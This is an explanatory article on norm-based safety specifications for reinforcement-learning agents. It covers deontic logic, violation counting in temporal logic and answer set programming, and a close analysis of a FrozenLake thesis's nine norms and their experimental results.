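# Norm-based safety specifications for reinforcement-learning agents

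## Reinforcement learning, norms and violations: the basic terms

A norm-based safety specification is a list of named rules for a learning agent, each with a formal test that comes out true exactly when the agent has broken the rule. A designer can then measure safety by running the agent from start to finish and counting how often each test comes out true. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The rules use the vocabulary of deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, prohibition and permission.

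An agent on a small grid starts on the bottom row and must reach a goal tile six tiles to its right. Halfway there, a strip of forbidden tiles, one tile wide and two high, rises from the bottom edge. The direct route takes six moves and runs through the strip; the shortest way round takes ten. Elsewhere the grid has holes, and falling into one ends the run. A tile is safe if it is not a hole and has no hole among its four neighbours, and the safe tiles form the safe area. The agent ought to reach the goal, keep off the forbidden tiles and stay in the safe area. If it leaves the safe area, it ought to go back. The grid resembles FrozenLake, a toy environment from OpenAI's Gym collection. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025) extends FrozenLake to test norms of this kind.

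### The learning problem

The *state* is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, which on this grid is the tile the agent stands on. The *actions* are left, down, right and up. The floor may be slippery. In Schmitt's modified FrozenLake, the chosen move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent slides to each side with probability 0.1. After every move the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, such as +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. A *policy* assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from the starting state to an end state or a step limit.

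Put together, these make a *Markov decision process*: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $Pr(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. (This matters for norms. If a rule depends on what happened ten moves ago, the designer has to build that piece of history into the state.) The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

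$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no slipping, the return is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for the six-move route through the strip and $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ for the ten-move detour. The reward includes no penalty for entering the strip, so a well-trained agent walks through it.

Schmitt's agents learn by *Q-learning*, a standard method that needs no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, it shifts that estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Over many episodes, the value of reaching the goal spreads from nearby states to those farther away in the grid.

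So far the agent has only tile numbers, so a rule about "forbidden" or "safe" tiles needs a *labelling function* to link tiles to those words. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, define it as a map from each state to the set of basic facts true in that state. A tile in the strip gets the label "forbidden", and a tile next to a hole gets the label "unsafe". Norm checks use only these labels, so if a forbidden tile is missing its label, the agent can stand on it without any violation being recorded. Neufeld and colleagues concede that a ready-made labelling function is a strong assumption for many real-world problems. They suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection from images, could supply it.

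### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A *norm* is a rule about what an agent ought, ought not or may do. Deontic logic writes $O(a)$ for "$a$ is obligatory", $F(a)$ for "$a$ is forbidden" and $P(a)$ for "$a$ is permitted". The prohibition $F(a)$ is the same as $O(\neg a)$, an obligation that $a$ not happen. Most norms are conditional. The notation $O(a \mid b)$ means that $a$ is obligatory when $b$ is true.

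Permissions can be weak or strong. Something is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a norm, such as "the agent may cross the strip when the way round is closed". *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) points out that an agent can leave a permission unused but cannot violate it. Permissions therefore never add to a violation count, though they can lower it by overriding another norm.

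Obligations also differ in their timing. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish three types:

- A *punctual* obligation falls due at once: "if you are outside the safe area, your next move must take you back."
- A *maintenance* obligation holds continuously until a deadline: "once past the strip, stay in the safe area until you reach the goal."
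- An *achievement* obligation requires something at least once before a deadline: "if you are outside the safe area, be back before the timer runs out."

Prohibitions form a large class of maintenance obligations, as Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, observed. Keeping off the strip means maintaining "not on a forbidden tile" for the whole episode. They also noticed that a missed achievement deadline can leave two quite different situations behind. An unpaid invoice must still be paid, but a wedding cake that arrives after the wedding is no use to anyone. Whoever writes the norm has to decide which case applies. (The labels are not uniform across the literature, either. Neufeld's 2023 dissertation uses "maintenance obligation" for a duty that binds whenever its trigger is true, like wearing a helmet while cycling,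 and tests it the way others test a punctual one.)

The meaning of a violation count depends on the type of obligation. An agent can violate a maintenance obligation at every step before the deadline, but it can violate an achievement obligation only once, when the deadline passes. The same ten steps outside the safe area may therefore count as ten violations if the norm is written as a maintenance obligation, but as only one if it is written as an achievement obligation.

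If a logic treats "reach the goal within twenty moves" as an obligation to make a temporal formula true, then obligations to reach it within twenty-one moves, twenty-two moves and so on also follow. Soldà and colleagues avoid that construction because an agent would then fulfil or violate any number of obligations that nobody had stated, making them impossible to count.

### Norms for after a violation

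The duty to go back to the safe area applies only because the agent has already broken another norm. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty* norm. The best-known example is James Forrester's "gentle murder": you ought not to murder; if you do murder, you ought to do it gently; and you do murder. Any reader accepts these three sentences together, and the sensible conclusion is that you ought to murder gently. But standard deontic logic, one of the earliest and most studied systems, derives a contradiction from them. In this logic, an obligation carries over to whatever it implies. Murdering gently implies murdering, so you ought to murder. But you also ought not to murder, and the system has an axiom under which nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

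Soldà and colleagues fix this by weakening the axiom. Their logic allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden at the same moment if the facts determine whether it takes place, because the agent has then violated one of the two norms. The conflict is a contradiction only if the facts leave open whether the act takes place.

Forrester's version of the problem does not arise for the grid norm, because the agent is outside the safe area now and ought to be inside it one move later. A different problem arises if the designer makes "always in the safe area" a condition that every acceptable run must meet. The first step outside makes that condition false for the entire run, whatever the agent does next. A run in which the agent returns quickly and one in which it wanders among the holes for fifty steps both fail, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one to the other. To express a requirement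 to go back, the formalism must allow for a violation and continue to judge what the agent does afterwards.

Replacing the pair of norms with a single rule that the agent may leave the safe area provided it returns would mean that leaving no longer counts as a violation. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) illustrates the problem with a holiday cottage that must have no fence but whose fence, if there is one, must be white. A white fence is better than one of another colour, but it still violates the ban on fences. On the grid, a quick trip out and back scores zero under the single rule, but one under the contrary-to-duty reading, for leaving. If the agent makes three further moves outside before it returns, it scores another three under the contrary-to-duty reading, for not going back.

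Neufeld distinguishes cases like these from compensatory norms, familiar from law, where meeting the second duty, such as paying a fine, makes up for breaching the first.

### Hard constraints, norms and rewards

"The agent must not enter the strip" can describe three different arrangements, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

As a *hard constraint*, a norm against entering a tile means the agent cannot choose to enter it. The edge of the grid in FrozenLake works this way, since an agent that moves up from the top row stays where it is. A designer can get a similar effect by removing the forbidden action from the agent's options. An act that cannot occur does not need to be counted. But removing an action does not stop a slip from carrying the agent onto the tile, and a designer who removes too many actions may leave the agent with none. Neufeld uses the term *normative deadlock*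 for a situation in which every available action breaks some norm.

If the sentence is a *norm*, the agent can still step on the tile, but doing so counts as a violation. Hatschka and colleagues consider this possibility of violation a main difference between norms and other constraints. Even in a deadlock, the agent's options can be compared, because one may involve fewer or less serious violations than another.

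Expressed as a *reward*, the sentence becomes a penalty $p$ for entering the strip. The agent incurs the penalty on its third move, so the direct route now has a value of $0.59 - 0.81p$, against $0.39$ for the detour, and the agent takes the detour only if $p$ is more than about 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold drops to about 0.04, a sixfold change in the penalty needed to enforce the same rule.

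Designers often attach penalties to norms, which is acceptable. They should then count violations separately from reward, because an agent can earn a high total reward while committing many violations if the reward it gains from them exceeds the penalties.

### Anderson's reduction

Defining a norm through its breach is older than reinforcement learning. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to do without a primitive notion of obligation. As Beirlaen and Straßer (2012) summarize in *An Andersonian Deontic Logic with Contextualized Sanctions*, he defined the deontic operators using ordinary necessity and possibility plus one constant, $s$, for a sanction. "$a$ is obligatory" becomes "necessarily, if $a$ fails, then $s$", and "$a$ is forbidden" becomes "necessarily, if $a$ happens, then $s$". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* list Anderson's papers under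 1956 and 1958, and a related proposal by Stig Kanger that was already circulating as a typescript in 1950.

A single $s$ is too coarse for counting violations because it shows that a norm was violated but not which one. Neufeld and colleagues adapt Anderson's idea by giving each norm its own *violation condition* (a formal test on what the agent did) and its own sanction (a number subtracted from the reward). Governatori and colleagues had earlier put violation and sanction into separate rules. For example, one rule derives that a customer has missed the invoice deadline, and another derives from this the duty to pay a fine. Some norms have only the first kind of rule, such as the norm that guests should arrive before dinner, which carries no fine for lateness. This separation lets the designer of a learning agent count violations of a norm without punishing them, which is useful for testing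 an agent that never trained on the norm.

### Two notations

*Linear temporal logic on finite traces* describes an episode as a finite sequence of label sets, one for each step. To the usual "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" it adds $\circ a$ ($a$ is true at the next step), $a\,U\,b$ ($a$ stays true until $b$ is), $\Box a$ ($a$ is always true) and $\Diamond a$ ($a$ is eventually true). "Never on a forbidden tile" is $\Box\neg\mathit{forbidden}$, and its violation condition is $\Diamond\,\mathit{forbidden}$. Such a formula is true or false of a whole sequence, so to get a count, Neufeld and colleagues translate it into a small state machine that reads the labels step by step and resets after each violation. The violation is what they formalise, because temporal logic has no formula that behaves as an obligation does. Their conditions for the three types, with trigger $b$, required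 fact $a$ and deadline $d$, are:

| Obligation | Violation condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | $\Diamond(b \wedge \neg a)$ | at some step $b$ is true and $a$ is not |
| Maintenance | $\Diamond(b \wedge (\neg d\;U\;\neg a))$ | after $b$, $a$ fails before $d$ has come |
| Achievement | $\Diamond(b \wedge (\neg a\;U\;d))$ | after $b$, $d$ comes before $a$ has |

Small choices in these formulas change how many violations are counted. Under the achievement condition in the table, an agent that returns to the safe area on the step when the timer runs out is too late, while in the logic of Soldà and colleagues it still complies. At the final step of an episode there is no next step, so $\circ\,\mathit{safe}$ is false, and an agent outside the safe area would be counted as violating the norm even though it had no move left. Writing the violation as $\mathit{unsafe} \wedge \circ\,\mathit{unsafe}$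 avoids this.

*Answer set programming* is a way of stating a search problem as a set of logical rules and leaving the search to a solver. A rule has the form "head :- body": if the body is true, so is the head. The word "not" in a body means that there is no evidence for a fact, which makes it easy to write defaults with exceptions. A solution, called an *answer set*, is a consistent set of facts that satisfies every rule and contains nothing the rules do not support; in a planning problem, each answer set is one possible plan. A rule with an empty head is a hard constraint and eliminates every plan that makes its body true. A *weak constraint*, written with a tilde, lets such plans through at a cost, which has a weight and a priority level. The solver first minimises the total cost at the highest level and uses lower levels only to choose among the plans that remain. "Never on a forbidden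 tile", for an agent at tile X at time T, looks like this as a hard constraint and then as a norm with weight 1 and level 2:

```
:- at(X,T), forbidden(X).
:~ at(X,T), forbidden(X). [1:2]
```

With the first line, no plan reaches the goal if the only route there crosses the strip. With the second, the solver returns the route with the fewest steps on forbidden tiles, unless a higher-level norm rules it out. Schmitt's planner runs on Telingo, a solver that combines the two notations by adding temporal operators over finite sequences to answer set rules.

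## FrozenLake: how the named norms are defined and counted

Schmitt carried out the FrozenLake study as a diploma thesis at TU Wien in Vienna. The agent has nine named norms to follow as it crosses a small frozen lake, and the appendix contains the code for all nine. The code lets readers work out exactly what each count measures, which is not always what the norm's name suggests.

### The extended lake

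In the original game, every tile is either frozen or a hole. One frozen tile is the start and another is the goal. The agent can stay in place only by pushing against the edge of the grid. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The game's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, also gives a limit of 100 steps on the standard four-by-four map and 200 on the eight-by-eight map. (The foundation now maintains the Gym collection under the name Gymnasium.) The only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, so a fall carries no penalty beyond missing that reward.

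On the original ice, the chosen move succeeds only one time in three. Otherwise the agent slides at a right angle to it, equally often to either side. Schmitt reduced the slipping to 10% on each side because the thesis relies on a planner that assumes every move succeeds, and its plans would be close to worthless on the original ice. In current versions of the game, setting the success rate to 0.8 reproduces Schmitt's version.

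Schmitt also added a second figure, the *traverser*, which follows a fixed path across the lake and sometimes jumps to a distant tile. It does not harm the agent, and the two may share a tile. The agent can see where the traverser is but does not know where it will go next. Some tiles are *cracked* and can hold only one figure. If both are on a cracked tile, it becomes a hole and the episode ends. On a level without a traverser, cracked tiles act as ordinary ice.

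Finally, a level can have up to three *presents*. Collecting one adds nothing to the reward for crossing the lake, but it does count in the planner's separate scoring: 100 points for the goal, 30 for a present, −100 for a hole and −1 for every move. A present disappears if the traverser reaches it before the agent does. If both arrive at once, the agent gets it.

The state consists of the agent's tile, the traverser's tile and the list of presents still on the ice. A four-by-four level with three presents therefore has at most 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 states. The state does not include the agent's last move, which one of the norms depends on.

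### The nine norms

Schmitt names each norm after its violation, so a high count is bad for every norm. The thesis text gives the number of norms as ten, but its table and the full listing in the appendix contain the same nine. The levels below are the defaults from the appendix, and a higher level means a more important norm. Individual experiments use other levels or only some of the norms.

| Violation | When it occurs | Default level |
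|---|---|---|
| `notReachedGoal` | the episode ends anywhere but on the goal tile | 4 |
| `leftSafeArea` | the agent goes from a safe tile to an unsafe one | 2 |
| `didNotReturnToSafeArea` | the agent was on an unsafe tile and one step later is still on an unsafe tile | 3 |
| `occupiedTraverserTile` | the agent and the traverser are on the same tile | 2 |
| `turnedOnTraverserTile` | the agent is on the traverser's tile and does not continue in the direction of its last move | 3 |
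| `stolePresent` | the agent enters a tile with a present | 3 |
| `missedPresents` | the episode ends with presents still on the ice | 3 |
| `movedAwayFromGoal` | a step takes the agent farther from the goal | 1 |
| `didNotMoveTowardsGoal` | a step does not bring the agent closer to the goal | 1 |

The goal norm, the two progress norms and the two safe-area norms are static, since they depend only on the map and the agent's own movements. The two traverser norms depend on the traverser, which moves in ways the agent cannot predict. The norms about presents are partly static, since presents don't move but the traverser can remove them.

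`notReachedGoal` ranks reaching the goal at level 4, so the planner can weigh it against the other norms on the same scale. Otherwise the norm carries the same information as the reward, because the agent earns +1 exactly when it obeys the norm. The average reward and the average number of violations therefore always sum to one.

The two progress norms are nearly duplicates. If distance means number of moves, any real move on the grid changes the distance to the goal by exactly one, so the norms differ only when the agent stays where it is, for example after sliding against the edge. Staying still violates only `didNotMoveTowardsGoal`, while a step away from the goal violates both. In the code, `didNotMoveTowardsGoal` also has an extra condition for an agent that chooses to push against the edge. A single push therefore meets the test twice, once when the agent chooses the move and again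 a step later because the distance has not changed. The planner never proposes such a move, so this does not affect its plans.

The two contrary-to-duty norms are returning to the safe area and going straight on from the traverser's tile. Each ranks one level above the norm whose violation triggers it, so by default staying outside the safe area is worse than leaving it.

A learned policy cannot reliably keep the duty to go straight on. It has one preferred action for "agent and traverser both on tile 6", whichever side the agent came from, and that action is straight on for only one direction of arrival. The planner can comply because it receives the last move actually made as a separate input. If the agent aimed right but slid down onto the traverser's tile, it ought to keep going down.

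### Where the norms conflict

`stolePresent` and `missedPresents` contradict each other. If both are in force, the agent violates the first for each present it takes and the second for each present that remains at the end. With three presents on the ice, the two counts add up to three unless the traverser collects some. Both norms have level 3, so they cancel out and the planner falls back on its 30 points per present. The agent can avoid violating either norm only by waiting until the traverser has collected every present.

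Other conflicts arise only on certain maps. On the grid with the forbidden strip, the ten-move detour includes two moves up, each of which takes the agent farther from the goal. The detour therefore violates each progress norm twice, for four violations in total, while the route through the strip violates neither. A designer who wants the agent to take detours has to rank the progress norms below the norm that requires them, as Schmitt's default levels do. The traverser can also block the only passage to the goal, and going straight on from the traverser's tile can take the agent out of the safe area.

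### From rule to count

The planner's copy of the norms is a set of answer set rules. Slightly simplified, the norm against leaving the safe area looks like this:

```
forbidden(leftSafeArea).
leftSafeArea :- currentState(N), not safe(N), 'currentState(B), safe(B).
currentViolation(forbidden(leftSafeArea)) :- forbidden(leftSafeArea), leftSafeArea.
level(leftSafeArea, 2).
```

The first line puts the prohibition in force. The second describes an event in which the agent is on an unsafe tile N after being on a safe tile B one step earlier. An apostrophe in front of a name refers to the previous step. The third line makes the event a violation if the prohibition is in force, and the last line gives the violation's level. If the designer deletes the first line, the solver still detects when the agent leaves the safe area but no longer counts it as a violation. Schmitt can therefore switch norms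 on and off between experiments without changing the model of the lake.

Eight of the nine norms are written as prohibitions, including some that most people would think of as duties. For example, the code expresses "return to the safe area" as a ban on not returning. The one explicit obligation is to reach the goal, and the code checks it only at the end, when there is no time left to fulfil it.

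An answer set either contains a fact at a given step or does not, so each norm except `missedPresents` can add at most one violation per step. The `missedPresents` rule produces a separate fact for every present left over, so an agent that leaves three behind receives three violations at the final step.

The planner uses the levels to compare plans. In the setting that Schmitt used most, violations are weak constraints, so a higher level always takes precedence over a lower one. The planner's points are at level 1 with the progress norms, where one violation cancels one point. No number of points can make up for a violation at level 2 or above. An alternative setting multiplies each violation count by its level and subtracts the result from the points.

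The choice between these settings can reverse what the agent does. Suppose `stolePresent` is in force and `missedPresents` is not. If the planner compares outcomes level by level, it leaves a present alone unless a norm of equal or higher rank is at stake, because 30 points at level 1 cannot outweigh a violation at level 3. If it subtracts penalties from the reward instead, it takes the present, which adds 30 points and incurs a penalty of only 3.

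The violations described so far are those the planner foresees along a possible route. Schmitt took part of the planning method from Adam and Eiter's *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. Schmitt also counts the violations that actually happen. For each configuration, he runs 100 trained policies 100 times each and reports the average number of violations of each norm per episode. The two counts can differ considerably because the planner assumes that the ice never slips and that the traverser stays where it is.

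### Counting trips outside the safe area

The table shows three short walks, where S is a safe tile and U is an unsafe one. The last column is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by its default level, as in the subtraction setting.

| Walk | `leftSafeArea` | `didNotReturnToSafeArea` | Total | Weighted by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-U-U-U-S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| S-U-U-S-S | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| S-U-S-U-S | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

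Every step onto an unsafe tile violates exactly one of the two norms. If the previous tile was safe, the agent has just left the safe area, and if it was unsafe, the agent has failed to return. The total is therefore the number of steps spent outside:

$$N_{\text{left}} + N_{\text{not returned}} = \text{number of steps that end on an unsafe tile}$$

S-U-U-S-S and S-U-S-U-S have the same total, but the agent goes out once and lingers in the first, while in the second it goes out twice and comes straight back each time. The second is better under Schmitt's levels, because failing to return is the more serious violation. If the designer swapped the two levels, the weighted totals would be 7, 5 and 6 in the order of the table, and S-U-U-S-S would become the best of the three walks.

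Other ways of counting give different results. If we count only departures, S-U-U-U-S and S-U-U-S-S are equally bad, and S-U-S-U-S is worse. If we count episodes with any violation, all three are equally bad.

The right count depends on the norm's purpose. If the norm is meant to keep the agent from falling in, time outside is a reasonable measure. Suppose that at each unsafe tile there is a hole to one side of the agent's chosen move, so that each of those moves carries a 10% risk of a fall. An agent that attempts either of the walks with two unsafe tiles falls in with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, and one that attempts S-U-U-U-S with probability $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$. The number of border crossings doesn't affect this risk. The extra weight on not returning therefore needs another justification, such as the view that persisting in a violation is worse than committing it.

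The disagreement between counting rules also appears on the game's standard four-by-four map. On the left below is the map, with S for the start, G for the goal, F for frozen tiles and H for holes. On the right is the same map with safe tiles marked "s" and unsafe ones "u", following Schmitt's definition:

```
S F F F      s u s u
F H F H      u H u H
F F F H      u u u H
H F F G      H u s u
```

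Taken literally, the definition makes only three tiles safe. Even the goal is unsafe, because there is a hole directly above it. One six-move route goes along the top and then down (right, right, down, down, down, right). It violates `leftSafeArea` three times and `didNotReturnToSafeArea` once. Another goes down the left side first (down, down, right, right, down, right). It violates `leftSafeArea` twice and `didNotReturnToSafeArea` three times. An agent that minimises departures from the safe area takes the left-hand route, which has two instead of three. An agent that minimises steps outside the safe area takes the top route, which has four instead of five. An agent that follows Schmitt's levels also takes the top route.

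Every route on this map violates the two norms at least four times in total. On a map with a safe path to the goal, four violations would be a poor result, so raw counts from different maps are not comparable. Averages also don't show how violations are distributed across episodes. An average of one violation per episode may mean one in every episode, or ten in every tenth episode and none in the rest.

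### Violations the agent did not choose

The violation count includes both violations caused by the agent sliding and those caused by its decisions, without separating them. Schmitt acknowledges that violations can occur beyond the agent's control, even when its plan obeys every norm.

Unintended violations need not be rare. If an agent walks five moves along a row of safe tiles beside a row of unsafe ones, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it out of the safe area, the probability of at least one such slide is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. On the original ice, it would be 87%. The agent can also slide while trying to return. Even when it chooses the right move, it slides sideways one time in five, and if it ends up on another unsafe tile, it violates `didNotReturnToSafeArea` despite trying to obey it.

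The traverser also causes involuntary violations. Schmitt's table describes `occupiedTraverserTile` as the agent moving onto the traverser's tile, but the code only tests whether the two are on the same tile. The agent therefore also violates the norm if it stays in place at the edge and the traverser moves onto its tile, or if both move onto the same empty tile. If they swap tiles in a single step, the code counts no violation because they never share a tile.

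*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) separates what an agent ought to do in an uncertain environment from what is actually happening, and the two can conflict. On the lake, one could therefore count choices instead of outcomes, recording a violation for every move that would break a norm if it went as intended. The agent on the five-move walk would then have no violations. An agent that tried to leave the safe area would get a violation even if it slid to another safe tile.

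But counting choices also misses differences in risk. An agent that walks along the border of the safe area takes a risk that an agent keeping to the middle avoids, yet both have a count of zero if neither ever chooses an unsafe tile. The ordinary count reflects this difference over many episodes, and Schmitt has 10,000 for each configuration. It is a fair way to compare two policies on the same map, but a poor way to judge a single run.

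A compromise would be to penalize each move by its probability of ending in a violation. The penalty would be 0.1 for a move along the border, zero for a move through the middle, and at least 0.8 for a deliberate step out. This requires the slip probabilities, which a simulation's designer knows but a real robot's designer usually has to estimate.

The program still has to register the slide, regardless of how it affects the score. An agent that slid out of the safe area has the same duty to return as one that walked out, so that duty has to depend on where the agent is, not how it got there.

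Some violations are unavoidable even when the agent doesn't slip. The norm requires the agent to return to a safe tile on its next move, but the first two tiles in the third row of the standard map have no safe neighbour. An agent on either of them violates the norm whatever it does.

A similar problem arises in *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026), where a simulated taxi must get to safety when a hurricane comes. The norms require the taxi to be in a safe place and to head towards one whenever it is not. When a supervising module restricted the taxi to the actions with the fewest violations, it violated the first duty about eight times per episode, averaged over 100 episodes, but never violated the second. The eight violations therefore mostly reflect travelling time. A similar norm on the lake, "move closer to the safe area", would give a stranded agent a duty it could comply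 with.

### Unsafe starts, early endings and the meaning of "safe"

The name `didNotReturnToSafeArea` implies that the agent was in the safe area to begin with, but the code only checks for two unsafe tiles in a row. An agent that starts next to a hole and walks U-U-S therefore gets one violation for not returning to the safe area, even though it had not been there before, and none for leaving it. The other contrary-to-duty norm does not have this problem, because the rule for `turnedOnTraverserTile` includes `occupiedTraverserTile` among its conditions. On random maps, the agent would start next to a hole roughly a third of the time, because the game's generator turns about a fifth of the tiles into holes and the starting corner has two neighbours.

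An agent that falls into a hole can have fewer violations than one that returns to the safe area, because the fall ends the episode. A safe tile has no hole next to it, so every fall starts on an unsafe tile. The hole is also unsafe, so the fall adds one violation of `didNotReturnToSafeArea`. An agent that leaves the safe area and falls in on its next move has two violations of the safe-area norms, while an agent that returns by the walk S-U-U-U-S has three.

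The fall also violates `notReachedGoal` at level 4, so while that norm is in force, the planner will not choose falling in over a route that reaches the goal. Reading the averages for each norm separately can mislead, since a policy may do well on the safe-area norms merely because its episodes are short. Dividing violations by the number of steps corrects for this. The agent that fell in has two violations in two steps, and the one that came back has three in four. But an agent can then lower its rate by taking extra steps inside the safe area.

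The last gap is in the definition of "safe", which depends only on whether any of the four neighbouring tiles is a hole, so one hole counts the same as three. An agent with one hole next to it can avoid all risk by stepping directly away, because it never slides backwards. With holes on three sides, the agent has only one way out, and it falls in 20% of the time because it can slide into the hole on its left or right. On one of Schmitt's levels, one present has a single hole near it and another has three, but both tiles count as unsafe.

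The agent's risk also depends on the direction it chooses. Schmitt describes a level on which the agent can get down the left edge without any risk by always choosing to move left. It then slides only up or down, so it can't fall into the one hole beside its path, which is on the right. Under the definition, the tile next to that hole is still unsafe.

By contrast, a cracked tile with no holes around it counts as safe even when the traverser is one step away, so an agent can obey both safe-area norms at every step and still fall through the ice.

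## FrozenLake: what agents trained with the norms did

In most of Schmitt's experiments, the agent is not penalized for breaking a norm. Its only reward is still +1 at the goal, and the norms influence it only through a planner that chooses some of its moves during training. The agent therefore learns a route that follows the norms only if the planner leads it along that route and the route reaches the goal.

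### Training and testing

The agent learns by Q-learning, with one table entry for every action in every state, a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning carries the goal reward back by one move per episode, so on a six-move route the reward would not reach the first move until the sixth success. Schmitt stores each episode and updates the table from the last move to the first. After a single success in a table of zeros, the first move then has a value of $0.3^6 \times 0.99^5 \approx 0.0007$. This is enough to make it the preferred move, because the other actions are still at zero.

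In the norm experiments, the planner usually chooses the agent's move when the agent enters a state for the first time. It searches for routes up to a set length and selects the first move of the best one. It still ignores slipping and the traverser's movements. At other times the agent follows its table, with some random moves for exploration. After training, the agent follows the table alone.

The planner greatly increased the return even when its only norm was to reach the goal. The return here is undiscounted, so it is the share of episodes that reach the goal. It rose from 0.01 to 0.47 on the map 6x4_A (the names give the size of the grid) and from about 0.2 to 0.61 on 7x4_A. The fair baseline for an agent trained with further norms is therefore an agent trained with this goal-only planner.

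All these figures come from one thesis and 13 hand-drawn maps, the largest with 64 tiles. Each figure is an average over 10,000 episodes, but the episodes come from only 100 learned policies, and runs of the same policy resemble each other. The standard error of a return of 0.61 could therefore be anywhere from about 0.005, if all policies were equally good, to about 0.05, if each policy either always succeeded or always failed, which would make the effective sample 100. Schmitt's significance tests treat the 10,000 entries as separate observations, which assumes the smallest error in that range. Repeated batches mostly agree to within 0.03, but on 7x4_B, four batches that should be interchangeable had returns between 0.30 and 0.43.

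### Staying in the safe area

The table gives the main results for the safe-area and traverser norms. A dash means that the thesis lists no count for that norm.

| Map | Norms besides the goal | Return | `leftSafeArea` | `didNotReturnToSafeArea` | `occupiedTraverserTile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x4_B | none | 0.61 | 2.76 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
| 4x4_B | traverser | 0.61 | 2.72 | 1.34 | 0.22 |
| 4x4_B | safe area | 0.85 | 2.29 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
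| 4x4_B | both | 0.84 | 2.28 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 7x4_A | none | 0.61 | 3.15 | 1.79 | – |
| 7x4_A | safe area | 0.68 | 3.57 | 0.38 | – |
| 6x4_B | none | 0.32 | – | – | 0.11 |
| 6x4_B | traverser | 0.13 | – | – | 0.11 |
| 7x4_C | none | 0.16 | – | – | 0.64 |
| 7x4_C | traverser and progress | 0.23 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 8x8_A | none | 0.57 | 2.51 | 2.65 | 0.07 |
| 8x8_A | traverser | 0.50 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 0.01 |
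| 8x8_A | traverser above safe area | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 8x8_B | none | 0.29 | 4.93 | 2.88 | – |
| 8x8_B | safe area | 0.80 | 1.89 | 0.69 | – |

Map 4x4_B has no completely safe route, but the one along the left and bottom edges is nearly safe. With the safe-area norms in the planner, the agents learned that route. They reached the goal far more often than without those norms and failed to return to the safe area about a quarter as often. But they met the traverser almost once per episode, instead of once every five or six episodes. This map has no cracked tiles, so a meeting broke a norm but did no harm. Adding the traverser norms to the safe-area norms hardly changed the number of meetings.

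The safe-area norms made the agent better at its task because they supplied information the planner lacked, namely that tiles next to holes are dangerous. The planner doesn't account for slipping, so it favors the shortest route. A fall forfeits the reward, so an agent that accounted for slipping would choose the safer route without any norm. An agent with an accurate planner, or with many more than the 50 training episodes used on this map, might gain much less from the norms.

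On 7x4_A, failures to return fell from 1.79 to 0.38 per episode, while departures rose from 3.15 to 3.57. Total time outside, the sum of the two counts, fell from 4.94 steps to 3.95. The agents replaced long stays outside with more frequent short trips. The default priority levels encourage this because they make the planner rank a route with four quick trips outside above a route with a single two-step trip. The new route was also longer, with 1.97 steps away from the goal instead of 0.73, which gave the agents more chances to slip out.

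The improvement in returning is larger than it looks, because every fall also counts as a failure to return. If every failed episode on 7x4_A ended in a fall, falls account for 0.32 of the remaining 0.38 violations. Apart from falling, the agents almost never stayed outside for a second step. The rise in return from 0.61 to 0.68 is less certain and could be chance if the policies differ a lot from one another.

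When Schmitt ranked a norm against moving away from the goal above the safe-area norms on 7x4_A, the agents went back to the short route, and failures to return rose to 1.56.

### Meeting the traverser

The traverser norms were much less successful, because the planner's information about the traverser is out of date as soon as the traverser moves. On 6x4_B, they cut the return from 0.32 to 0.13 and left the number of meetings at 0.11. When the traverser blocked the way, the planner sent the agent back to look for another route. If the traverser then moved onto that route, the planner sent the agent back again. The goal norm has the highest priority but did not stop this, because a plan violates it only if its last step is not on the goal, and each new plan ended on the goal. Steps away from the goal rose from 1.87 to 3.37 per episode. Adding the norm against such steps left the return at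 0.13.

On 7x4_C, the agent and the traverser walk towards each other along the top row and meet on a cracked tile, which breaks. Waiting one step would prevent the meeting. The goal-only planner doesn't predict the meeting and moves the agent onto the tile, so training with it gave a return of about 0.15, worse than the 0.25 without any planner. The traverser and progress norms together cut the meetings from 0.64 to 0.02, but the return rose only to 0.23. Calling the goal-only planner at random moments instead of on every first visit gave a return of 0.41, because the agent could then learn more from experience.

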